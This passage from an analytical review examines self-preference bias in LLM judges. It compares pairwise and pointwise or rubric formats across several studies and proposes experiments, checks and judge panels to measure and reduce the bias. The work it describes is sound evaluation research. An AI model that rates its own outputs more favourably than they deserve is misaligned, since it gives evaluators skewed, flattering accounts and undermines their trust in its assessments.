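### Large self-preference without a rival answer

Pombal and colleagues found their largest ratio in a test that didn't show the judge any competing answers. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 judged whether a program would pass each of a set of tests. It wrongly passed its own programs on 128 of the 337 tests they had failed (38%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. The ratio was therefore about 20 and the difference 36 percentage points, so GPT-5's self-preference looks large by either measure.

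GPT-5 was an extreme case. The ratios of the other eleven judges ranged from 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B to 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B, and four of the eleven were between 0.9 and 1.2. Judges can evidently still favor their own answers when they score one answer at a time against a rubric, but most models do not do so strongly.

The published 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests, which treats the verdicts as independent. But tests of the same program often fail for the same reason, and a judge that overlooks one bug may wrongly pass all of them.

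GPT-5 may also have misread a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it, and so judged an incorrect program to be correct. This is not quite the same as favouring its own work, because it would make the same mistake about an identical program by another model. The comparisons with similarly capable models on tests that both had failed reduce this concern but don't remove it, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

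Pombal and colleagues also grouped the programs by how often the twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 for programs judged correctly 50% to 70% of the time, and about 7 for those in the 70% to 80% range. In the 80% to 90% range, GPT-5 gave itself no false passes. Its self-preference was therefore concentrated in hard-to-judge programs, although it remained high across several levels of difficulty.

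The high ratio on LiveCodeBench is better supported than GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 on IFEval's individual criteria, which the paper presents as the worst case on that benchmark. GPT-5's answers failed only 32 IFEval criteria, and as the judge it wrongly passed seven of them. If it had wrongly passed its own failures at its average rate for unrelated models, it would have passed about five. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so those criteria alone do not show whether GPT-5 favoured itself.

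On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own medical answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after Pombal and colleagues corrected for GPT-5's general strictness. Part of this bonus may reflect a difference of opinion with the panel, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5's answers higher than the panel did, by 1.9 points after the same correction. But all nine open-weight judges scored them lower than the panel did, including GPT-oss-120B, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5. Measured against Claude Sonnet's score instead of the panel's, GPT-5's bonus to itself was about 2.8 points.

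For other judges, the HealthBench results depend on the measure. Llama 4 Scout gave itself a bonus of 2.6 points but had an HSPP ratio of 0.80, which suggests a bias against itself. Gemma 3 27B took 1.1 points off its own score but had a ratio of 1.10. The two measures gave opposite results for seven of the twelve judges. This can happen because the ratio counts only undeserved credit, while the score also falls when a judge wrongly withholds credit. Because changing the measure can reverse the result within one format, a comparison between formats needs more than one measure.

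No program can check which judgments are correct on HealthBench, and the panel included a model from each judge's own family. When Pombal and colleagues removed GPT-oss-120B from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, so the original panel may have hidden some of GPT-5's self-preference.

None of these HealthBench or LiveCodeBench results has a pairwise counterpart. We don't know whether GPT-5 would have favoured itself even more in a direct comparison, or whether seeing a correct program beside its own would have helped it notice the bug. The IFEval comparison doesn't answer either question, because it didn't include GPT-5 and tested a much simpler kind of judgment.

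### How the direct evidence compares

Yagubyan's experiment on verdict consistency also used both formats on the same answers. GPT-4o-mini's pairwise choices may show a slight self-preference that its scores did not, but position bias or a real difference in quality could also explain those choices.

The table compares these tests with the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which the form of the verdict changed but the judges always saw the competing answers.

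| Study | Judges and material | Formats | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Three models, summaries of 2,000 news articles | Pairwise comparison in both orders; ratings from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 favoured itself in both formats; GPT-3.5's choices varied by dataset; Llama 2 barely distinguished the summaries | The two scores have different ranges, and nobody checked the summaries' quality |
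| Pombal and colleagues, format comparison | Nine open-weight models, 541 IFEval prompts | Pairwise comparison in both orders; direct scoring; rubric scoring | More self-preference in pairwise comparison, similar levels in the other formats | No printed pairwise values, no closed models, and a direct score that counts criteria |
| Pombal and colleagues, further rubric tests | Twelve models, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench | Rubric scoring only | GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 on programs and gave itself 4.6 extra points on medical answers | No pairwise comparison |
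| Yagubyan | Two models, 29 questions, one judge with answers of its own | Pairwise comparison in random order; scores from 1 to 10 | GPT-4o-mini's choices leaned towards its own answers, but its scores showed no significant preference | Very small, and position bias could explain the choices |
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight models, 620 medical questions | Ranks and scores in the same response | All eight judges favoured themselves in their ranks, but not all did in their raw scores | Judges never scored an answer alone |

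## Why comparing two answers might strengthen self-preference, and evidence against it

Both direct comparisons of the formats found stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison, but neither shows why. A judge may recognise its own answer more easily when it can compare it with another. Having to choose a winner may also reveal a slight preference that rounded scores would hide. Seeing two answers together may lead a judge to give more weight to style and less to whether the answers do what the user asked. There is also an opposing argument that judges favour themselves more when they score one answer at a time.

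### Recognising an answer by contrast

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, and recognise it more easily in pairs, both self-recognition and self-preference should be lower when they see one answer at a time. Panickssery and colleagues tested self-recognition in both formats, asking the model either to pick which of two summaries it had written or to answer yes or no to whether it had written a single summary. The table shows the results for the XSUM articles, with the preference scores from the same study. A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference, and the single-summary figures are averaged over comparisons with the other two models and the human writers.

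| Judge | Recognition in pairs | Recognition of single summaries | Preference in pairs | Preference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.532 | 0.582 | 0.509 |
| Llama 2 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to recognise its summaries | 0.896 | 0.626 | 0.898 | 0.620 |

GPT-4's recognition score fell about a quarter of the way to 0.5, while its preference score fell about three-quarters of the way. Taken at face value, the loss of recognition is too small to explain the loss of preference, but the single-summary scores are hard to compare with the pairwise ones. Each single-summary score is the model's confidence that it wrote its own summary, divided by the sum of its confidence that it wrote that summary and its confidence that it wrote the other one. GPT-4 nearly always answered "no" when asked whether it had written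 a summary. If it gave a 2% chance to having written its own and a 1% chance to having written the other, its score would be 0.67, even though it would answer "no" both times. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes" to everything, and confidences of 98% and 90% give a score of only 0.52.

Training gives stronger evidence that self-recognition and self-preference are linked. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own XSUM summaries from pairs, its preference for them rose almost exactly in step with its recognition. On the CNN articles, which were not part of the training, recognition rose from 0.481 to 0.738 and preference from 0.431 to 0.75.

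However, training on unrelated tasks had a similar effect. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, its recognition score on CNN was 0.169 and its preference score was 0.188. It probably kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was. Panickssery and colleagues count these models as support for their hypothesis because they fall on the same line as the others. But the line could also appear because training makes a model give the same answer to two similar questions that both ask for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to pick its own summary might then pick it again when asked which is better, without favouring it for being its own.

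The results for single summaries are less open to this objection, because the training used only pairs, while the tests asked for a yes or no, or a rating from 1 to 5. After training, GPT-3.5 recognised single XSUM summaries better and also rated its own higher. The link between self-recognition and self-preference therefore does not depend on seeing two summaries together. The link is also not proportional, since a version trained on CNN pairs recognised single XSUM summaries better still, at 0.686, but favoured its own less, at 0.560.

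Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source. With correct labels on XSUM, GPT-4's pairwise preference for its own summaries was 0.73. With the labels swapped it was 0.32, so GPT-4 mostly preferred the summary labelled as its own. On CNN the swap made little difference (0.94 against 0.89), so something in the summaries themselves must have decided most of those choices.

The clearest sign that recognition matters even when judges see only one answer comes from Pombal and colleagues' rubric tests on LiveCodeBench. The HSPP ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised the programs as their own and 0.72 when they did not. This gap should not have appeared if recognition mattered only when judges compared two answers. But the judges may have been more likely to claim programs they believed were correct, in which case their favourable opinion would explain both the claim and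 the lenient marking.

### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, took the opposite approach and made it harder for judges to recognise their own answers. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 4,200 words and explained their choices. Each model then compared its own answers with the others', seeing each pair in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge picked the same one both times. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of these pairs, although its own answer was right in only 66%.

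In a separate prompt, each judge tried to identify its own answer. When a judge's own answer was wrong, claiming it correlated with preferring it, at 0.63. This alone does not show that recognition causes the preference. If a judge rates option C as correct, that could lead it both to prefer the answer that chose C and to guess that it wrote that answer.

Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and voted for their own wrong answers less often. The edits don't seem to have made the answers worse, since people found the two versions equally good in a sample of 500. The same edits changed verdicts much less when the judge compared answers by two other models. Restyling computer programs without changing what they did had a similar effect on two Llama judges.

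In a more thorough disguise, the judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had its style. Recognition and self-preference both rose, though they should have fallen further if the judge had been identifying its own answer by a contrast in style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, the judge relies on which answer it agrees with.

They tested this by swapping the explanations, so that the judge's chosen option came with the rival's reasoning and the rival's option came with the judge's. The three stronger models picked the rival's correct option more often when it came with their own reasoning. The two weaker models stuck with their own wrong option more often. So style and agreement can both produce self-preference, and how much each matters depends on the judge.

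These experiments used only pairwise comparison, so they can't show whether seeing a competing answer makes a judge's recognition of its own answer distort its judgment more. They do suggest that a judge may still agree with its own mistakes when it scores an answer alone, as GPT-5 may have done with its programs. A preference for familiar wording could depend more on comparison, but nobody has tested the two-word edits on pointwise scores.

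### A slight preference that only a choice reveals

Pairwise comparison may only reveal slight preferences that rounding hides in pointwise scores. If so, it makes self-preference look stronger without strengthening it. This explanation fits the evidence that other studies found many ties in pointwise scores, and that Yagubyan found judges often picked a consistent winner between answers with nearly equal average scores.

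The medical study supports it more directly. Self-preference was roughly twice as large in the rankings as in the scores. The judges saw all eight answers in both cases, so being able to recognize their own answer by comparing it with the others can't explain the gap.

If this were the whole explanation, finer scores should show as much self-preference as choices do. The news-summary study allows a rough check, because its ratings were not rounded to whole numbers. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average of 4.4 out of 5, its rating scores imply that it gave the others 3.6 on XSUM and 4.0 on CNN. Those gaps would produce its pairwise scores of 0.705 and 0.912 if the noise in each rating had a standard deviation of about 1.0 on XSUM but only 0.2 on CNN.

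The noise could differ fivefold because the summaries were of different kinds, but that seems like a large difference for one judge using one scale. The calculation also averages over very different rivals, and GPT-4 rated the human XSUM summaries especially low. The calculation is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that choices and ratings simply reflect the same preference.

Pombal and colleagues let their pairwise judges declare a tie, so the judges did not have to pick a winner. If the judges used that option, forced choice is less likely to explain the result.

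### Style may count for more in a comparison

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested whether comparing two answers makes judges easier to mislead. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. One instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The misleading one lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, disease detection and several other uses, and a judge may reward it for being more comprehensive.

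Each judge compared the two answers directly and also rated each one from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt. Each rating was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so rounding did not produce ties. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench-Chat, in which the better answer was not disguised in this way. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human verdicts, and its third column of figures is for PRePair, a method that combines the two formats.

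| Judge | Misleading pairs, rated separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, PRePair | Ordinary pairs, rated separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

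All four judges did worse on the misleading pairs when they compared the answers, but better on the ordinary pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on only 36% of the misleading pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the misleading answers. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, whose loss of 1.9 points amounts to six pairs and could be chance.

Jeong and colleagues had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. The comparison seems to have changed how much the flaw counted in the verdict, not whether the judge detected it.

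PRePair has the judge analyse each answer in a separate prompt, then compare the answers with both analyses provided. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. When the judge wrote the same kind of analyses while seeing both answers, its accuracy was only 37.6%, so most of the gain came from considering each answer alone rather than from writing more. GPT-4o gained almost nothing, scoring 86.2% whether it analysed the answers separately or together.

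Jeong and colleagues did not measure self-preference. Their misleading answers appealed to judges through features such as length, tone and polish, regardless of who wrote them. The result applies to self-preference only if a judge's own style influences it in the same way. If so, comparison should strengthen self-preference most when the judge's own answer reads well but fails the task, and least when the two answers differ only in how well they are written. PRePair should then reduce self-preference too, but nobody has tested this.

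A judge might prefer its own style because it is familiar. A common measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive word of a text. Models usually have low perplexity on their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that judges rated low-perplexity texts more highly than people did, whether or not the judges had written them. If self-preference is a side effect of a preference for predictable text, J would also favour a rival that writes like J.

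Pombal and colleagues later found that familiarity did not explain away the self-preference in their rubric tests. Familiarity also has no obvious connection to format. A text is equally predictable to a model whether it appears alone or beside another, so familiarity by itself should raise the text's score as well as its chance of being chosen. It could explain a difference between the formats only if judges gave it more weight in comparisons, as they seem to do with length and polish.

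### The case that pointwise scoring is worse

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, argue that judges are more prone to self-preference when they score answers separately. They point to the halo effect, in which one attractive feature raises a judge's ratings of everything else. Suppose J scores its own answer about stale bread on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The familiar four-sentence format leads J to give a 9 for clarity, and raises the other four scores as well. If J instead had to choose the more accurate of two answers, it would have to compare their facts, and the format should matter less.

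To test this, Yang and colleagues first needed pairs of answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, and two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. This threshold is narrow, since the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. But three people who grouped similar answers agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample weighted toward hard cases.

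Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with others of equal quality, in both orders. Yang and colleagues define self-preference as:

Share of pairs in which J picks its own answer in both orders − share of other models' pairs in which J picks a designated answer in both orders

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score. It picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time, a difference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, at −0.229. Of the twenty models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' and three did neither. Pairwise comparison therefore does not make every judge favour itself. However, seven of the twenty judged poorly, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the gap in quality was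 large.

Subtracting the second share corrects only for reversals. Yang and colleagues say it removes the effect of the judge's general taste in style, but their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn. Any taste for one answer over the other therefore cancels out of the second share, which equals half the rate at which J gives consistent verdicts. A judge that likes numbered lists, and writes them, would get a positive score whether or not it recognised its own work.

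The proposed remedy is to have the judge compare the answers on each of the five dimensions and choose the one that wins on a majority of them. Yang and colleagues tested this on the four judges with the strongest self-preference. They also tested having these judges explain their reasoning before giving a single overall verdict.

| Judge | Original self-preference | Reasoning first | Five dimensions | Reduction with five dimensions |
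|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.133 | 26.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 21.1% |

The average reduction was 31.5%, but LongCat accounts for much of it, and the other three judges averaged 19%. Yang and colleagues put the typical standard error of a self-preference score at about 0.022, so DeepSeek's fall of 0.020 could easily be chance. For Gemma 3 27B, having the judge reason first worked almost as well as having it use five dimensions.

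### Did the format change at all?

The paper describes the original method as pointwise scoring on five dimensions. If so, the experiment changed two things for LongCat and the other judges. They saw a rival's answer, and they chose a winner on each dimension instead of scoring it. Either change could have caused a reduction in self-preference.

But the original figures in the table are identical to the four judges' scores in the main experiment, where they saw two answers and replied "A" or "B". Both methods therefore appear to have been pairwise, with the judges first making one overall choice and then a choice guided by five dimensions. If so, the reduction is evidence for breaking a judgment into parts, but it doesn't show whether pointwise scoring is worse.

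The judges also may not have voted on each dimension. The prompt in the paper's appendix tells the judge to choose A or B on all five, but then to make a final decision "based on overall quality" and output only a single letter, so there are no separate votes to count. The benefit may have come from prompting the judge to consider accuracy and depth as well as its general impression.

Majority voting does not inherently reduce bias. Suppose J has a 60% chance of favouring its own answer on each dimension, independently of the others. Its answer will then win at least three of the five votes 68% of the time, so voting increases the bias. If a halo effect makes J vote the same way on every dimension, its answer wins 60% of the time. Voting reduces self-preference only if the separate questions make J fairer on most of the dimensions.

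In a halo effect, one appealing feature raises a judge's marks on every criterion. If this contributed to self-preference, judging the criteria separately should reduce it. But in Pombal and colleagues' rubric tests, self-preference was slightly higher when judges marked one criterion at a time than when they marked all of them together. This is a reason to doubt that halo effects contribute, although the criteria were mostly mechanical, and a halo can affect those less than it can affect a score for depth.

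The halo argument is still plausible for open-ended scoring on several dimensions, but Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it against pairwise comparison. Direct comparisons of the two formats, despite their weaknesses, suggest the opposite of what the argument predicts.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary the format and the number of dimensions separately. The same judges would evaluate the same answers in four ways: one overall score for each answer, five scores for each answer, one overall choice between two answers, and five choices between them. If the halo argument is right, moving from one judgment to five should reduce self-preference in pairwise comparison but not in pointwise scoring, where the same impression would raise all five scores. If breaking up the judgment reduces self-preference by itself, it should do so in both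 formats.

A few more conditions would separate the other explanations.

| Change to the test | Result to look for | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rival's answer, but still ask for a score for each | Self-preference rises | The rival's presence changes the bias, through recognition or through style |
| Keep both answers in view, but ask for a choice instead of scores | Self-preference rises | Choices reveal preferences that scores hide |
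| Replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, in both formats | Self-preference falls more in pairwise comparison | A rival makes the judge's own text easier to recognise |
| Have the judge analyse each answer alone before comparing them | Self-preference falls | Comparison gives too much weight to style |

Every condition would need repeated scores to estimate the noise, and a control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used, which replaces the judge's own answer with another model's answer of similar quality.

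The experiment would need more prompts than Yang and colleagues' 100, which gave a standard error of 0.022. Testing whether five dimensions help more in one format than in the other requires combining four such estimates, which doubles the error to about 0.044 if the estimates are independent. Only a difference of at least about 0.09 would then stand out clearly from chance. Detecting a difference of 0.04 would take around 500 prompts, or fewer if results for the same prompts rise and fall together across the four conditions.

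## Choosing a judging format and checking it for self-preference

When the judge or a related model is also being evaluated, most of the evaluation's design depends on whether an unrelated judge is available, whether the result must be a ranking or an absolute score, how close the answers are in quality, and whether a program or people can supply reference judgments. The organiser can then run a check on a few hundred prompts to estimate how much the judge favours itself.

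### Can an unrelated judge do the work?

If an unrelated judge is good enough, the organiser should use it and choose the format based on accuracy and cost. The stronger self-preference that studies found in pairwise comparison is then no longer a reason to avoid that format.

Another model from the same developer is a poor substitute judge. When Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 judge programs, it wrongly passed failures by GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 9.0 for GPT-5's programs and 6.0 for its own. The 9.0 may partly reflect how hard GPT-5's mistakes are to spot. On IFEval's simple instructions, the two models' ratios for each other's answers were only 1.2 and 1.5.

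A judge from a different developer may still favour the model it evaluates. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that LLM judges significantly favoured search systems that use language models to rank their results, so a judge may favour language models' output in general.

When only the contestants are capable enough to judge, and there are at least three of them, each can judge the others and skip its own answers. This is simplest in pairwise comparison, because a judge can still compare any two answers by other models. In pointwise scoring, the organiser has to correct for differences in the judges' strictness, because a different set of judges scores each contestant. If a single contestant has to judge everything, the direct evidence favours pointwise scoring, but it comes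 mostly from open-weight models checking whether answers follow simple instructions.

### Is a ranking or an absolute score needed?

A pairwise verdict shows which answer is better, but both answers may be unsafe. A hospital deciding whether a chatbot is good enough to use therefore needs pointwise or rubric scoring. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs only a ranking, which either format can provide.

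Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments than pointwise scoring when there are many contestants. In one tournament, ten models judged each other's answers to 500 prompts, which took 450,000 judgments. Scoring every answer once with every judge would have taken 50,000. Comparing each contestant with a fixed baseline requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair, but the baseline should not come from the judge's own model family.

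For absolute scores, rubrics let people check each verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, lists self-preference among the known problems with LLM judges. It also cites studies in which a simple rubric-based judge matched or outperformed more complex methods.

The wording of a rubric can affect self-preference. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues estimated which criteria made judges more likely to give their own answers false credit. Compared with criteria with no assigned theme, the odds ratio for a judge's own answers was about twice as high on emergency referrals and global health, and 6.5 times as high on communication, although the 95% interval for communication runs from 1.1 to 38. Criteria that describe a fault, such as "is overly verbose", raised the odds ratio by only 8%. An organiser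 can replace a criterion about tone with more specific ones, such as whether the answer tells the patient when to call an ambulance.

Removing criteria on which judges disagree also reduced self-preference on IFEval. But these may be the difficult criteria that separate the best models from the rest.

### Are the answers close in quality?

If one answer is plainly better, either format will usually pick it, and pointwise scoring costs less to run. If the answers are close, a judge will often give them the same score, but pairwise comparison can reveal differences between them. A pilot of 50 prompts in both formats would show how common ties are.

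The more sensitive format isn't always more accurate. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests on RewardBench in which GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time in pairwise comparison and 88.0% in pointwise scoring, while smaller models tended to do better with pointwise scoring. But Jeong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better in pairwise comparison on ordinary pairs. It is therefore safer to test both formats with the actual judge than to choose one based on the model's size.

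Self-preference also changes the most verdicts when answers are close, so an organiser who chooses pairwise comparison for its sensitivity has more reason to find an unrelated judge or measure the bias. Balog and colleagues add that judges have limited ability to detect subtle differences between systems, so a clear verdict on a close pair may still be wrong.

### Can a program or people supply reference judgments?

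If a program can check every answer, the organiser doesn't need a judge. More often, a program can check only part of the task, such as whether code passes its tests but not whether it is readable. The organiser can use the checkable part to compare how often the judge wrongly credits its own answers with how often it wrongly credits others'. A judge that rarely gives false credit on tests may still favour its own answers on readability.

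Researchers can check both formats against human verdicts on pairs, comparing them with a pairwise judge's choices or with the order of a pointwise judge's scores. Human scores are harder to use, since people also differ in strictness. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology in which about 1,000 human ratings could give reliable results if divided well between examples and raters. When only the majority verdict matters, many examples with few raters each work best, which suggests using about 330 pairs with three raters each. Capturing the full range of opinion takes more than ten raters per example.

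The raters should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's and were more confident, but worked no faster. The model then appeared more accurate when tested against those labels.

A high rate of agreement with people can be misleading. According to Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges, as reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test answers are good. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% agrees with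 people 89% of the time, slightly less than the 90% for a judge that approves everything.

Google recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. One such measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in the example approves 93.9% of the feedback, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.939 + 0.1 × 0.061, or about 85%. Kappa is then only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

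A judge can favour its own answers and still have a high kappa if those answers are a small part of the test. Suppose J is one of eight contestants, and it judges 90% of the others' answers correctly but only 80% of its own. Its overall accuracy is still almost 89%. The organiser should calculate agreement separately for the judge's own answers, and check whether the errors favour them.

### A check on 200 prompts

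Suppose J and R have each answered 200 prompts, and J has to judge the answers. No reference judgments are available, so several outside judges evaluate the same answers, and their majority verdict on each pair counts as one result. J and the outside judges compare every pair in both orders and also score every answer separately. The results below are invented. In the shares, a tie or a verdict that reverses with the order counts as half a win.

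| Judge and format | J's answer wins | Reversal or tie | R's answer wins | J's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, pairwise | 90 | 60 | 50 | 60% |
| Outside judges, pairwise | 80 | 50 | 70 | 52.5% |
| J, scores | 70 | 90 | 40 | 57.5% |
| Outside judges, scores | 60 | 90 | 50 | 52.5% |

J gives itself 7.5 percentage points more than the outside judges do in pairwise comparison and 5 points more in pointwise scoring. To see whether chance could explain this, we can give each prompt a value of 1 if J's answer wins, 0.5 for a reversal or tie, and 0 if R's answer wins. In pairwise comparison, these values have a standard deviation of 0.406 for J and 0.432 for the outside judges. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives standard errors of 2.9 and 3.1 points. If we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent, the 95% margin for the difference is:

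1.96 × √(2.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 8 points

The true excess in pairwise comparison could therefore be between about −1 and 16 points. The margin of error for pointwise scoring is about 7 points, so the excess there could also be zero. The difference between the formats is 2.5 points, with a margin of 11. By this calculation, the results from 200 prompts don't establish that J favours itself or that the format matters.

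However, the verdicts are not independent, because J and the outside judges evaluated the same answers. If J's answer is plainly better on some prompts, both will favour it there, and subtracting one result from the other for each prompt cancels out this shared variation. Suppose the pairwise results are as follows.

| J's value minus the outside judges' value | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
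| Number of prompts | 6 | 26 | 112 | 44 | 12 |

The average is still 7.5 points, but the margin falls to 5.7, so the excess is clearly above zero. If the scores agree about as closely, their excess of 5 points has a margin of about 5, so it is borderline.

The observed difference between the formats, 2.5 points, is too small to show that J is biased only in pairwise comparison. To compare the formats, we have to subtract the excess in scores from the excess in choices on each prompt and calculate a margin of error for that difference. The margin is about 5.4 points if the two excesses have a correlation of 0.5, and 7.6 if they are uncorrelated.

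Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points between the formats would take about 1,900 prompts if their results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, or 3,800 if they were uncorrelated. Without pairing by prompt, it would take about 7,800.

Large biases can be detected with far fewer comparisons than small ones. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of 65% when 50% is expected. A win rate of 57.5% would take about 460 comparisons to detect with the same probability.

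The organiser can also estimate the margins with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing prompts and recalculates the result. Each draw should take a prompt with all its verdicts, in both formats and from every judge. Drawing individual verdicts would lose the benefit of pairing.

Evaluators should decide in advance how to count ties and reversals. If we exclude them from the example, the excess is 11 points in pairwise comparison and 9 in pointwise scoring.

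A reliable excess could still come from a difference in taste. J may dislike R's answers more than the outside judges do, whoever wrote the alternative. The organiser can check this by replacing J's answers with another model's, a control similar to Roytburg and colleagues'. If the excess hardly changes, self-preference is probably not the cause.

### Judge panels

A panel gives a biased judge only one vote among several. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from different families by majority vote. The table compares each model's HSPP ratio for its own answers with the panel's ratio for the same answers. All the verdicts come from rubric scoring.

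| Panel member | LiveCodeBench, judging alone | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel significantly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen. None of the changes on IFEval was significant.

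The panel's ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 may not be self-preference, since at least two other models had to agree before a failed test could pass. GPT-5's programs contain subtler mistakes, which the other judges may also miss. The low ratios for Gemma and Llama fit this explanation, because weaker models' mistakes are often easier to spot.

Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. On criteria that every model's answer had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict about which ones to pass. If the errors of five judges have a correlation of 0.3, their average is about as precise as the average of 2.3 independent judges. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

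It is less clear which models to include. Pombal and colleagues credit the panel's success mainly to accurate members. But in their analysis of 2,497 possible panels, more accurate members had more self-preference. The analysis also averages the members' individual ratios, so it doesn't show how the panels would have voted.

The format affects how much a panel dilutes one judge's bias. Suppose model J is one of five judges, and the other four each independently have an even chance of voting for J's answer. They split two against two 37.5% of the time, and J then casts the deciding vote. If bias raises J's chance of voting for itself from 50% to 60%, its chance of winning the majority rises by 3.75 percentage points. With averaged votes, J's expected share of the vote would rise by 2 percentage points. Averaging scores likewise reduces a 0.5-point bonus that J gives itself to 0.1 points, provided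 that the same five judges score every contestant.

A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. In AICET's tests, majority voting reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid reduced that error to 2.8%. This threshold worked because the judges called feedback valid too often, and it might reject too much with stricter judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a correction based on five sets of human labels reduced the largest error to 1.2%. These results don't measure self-preference, but they suggest that some human labels can help more than additional judges.

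### UDA for pairwise tournaments

Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment (UDA) corrects the Elo ratings that judges produce in pairwise tournaments. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected.

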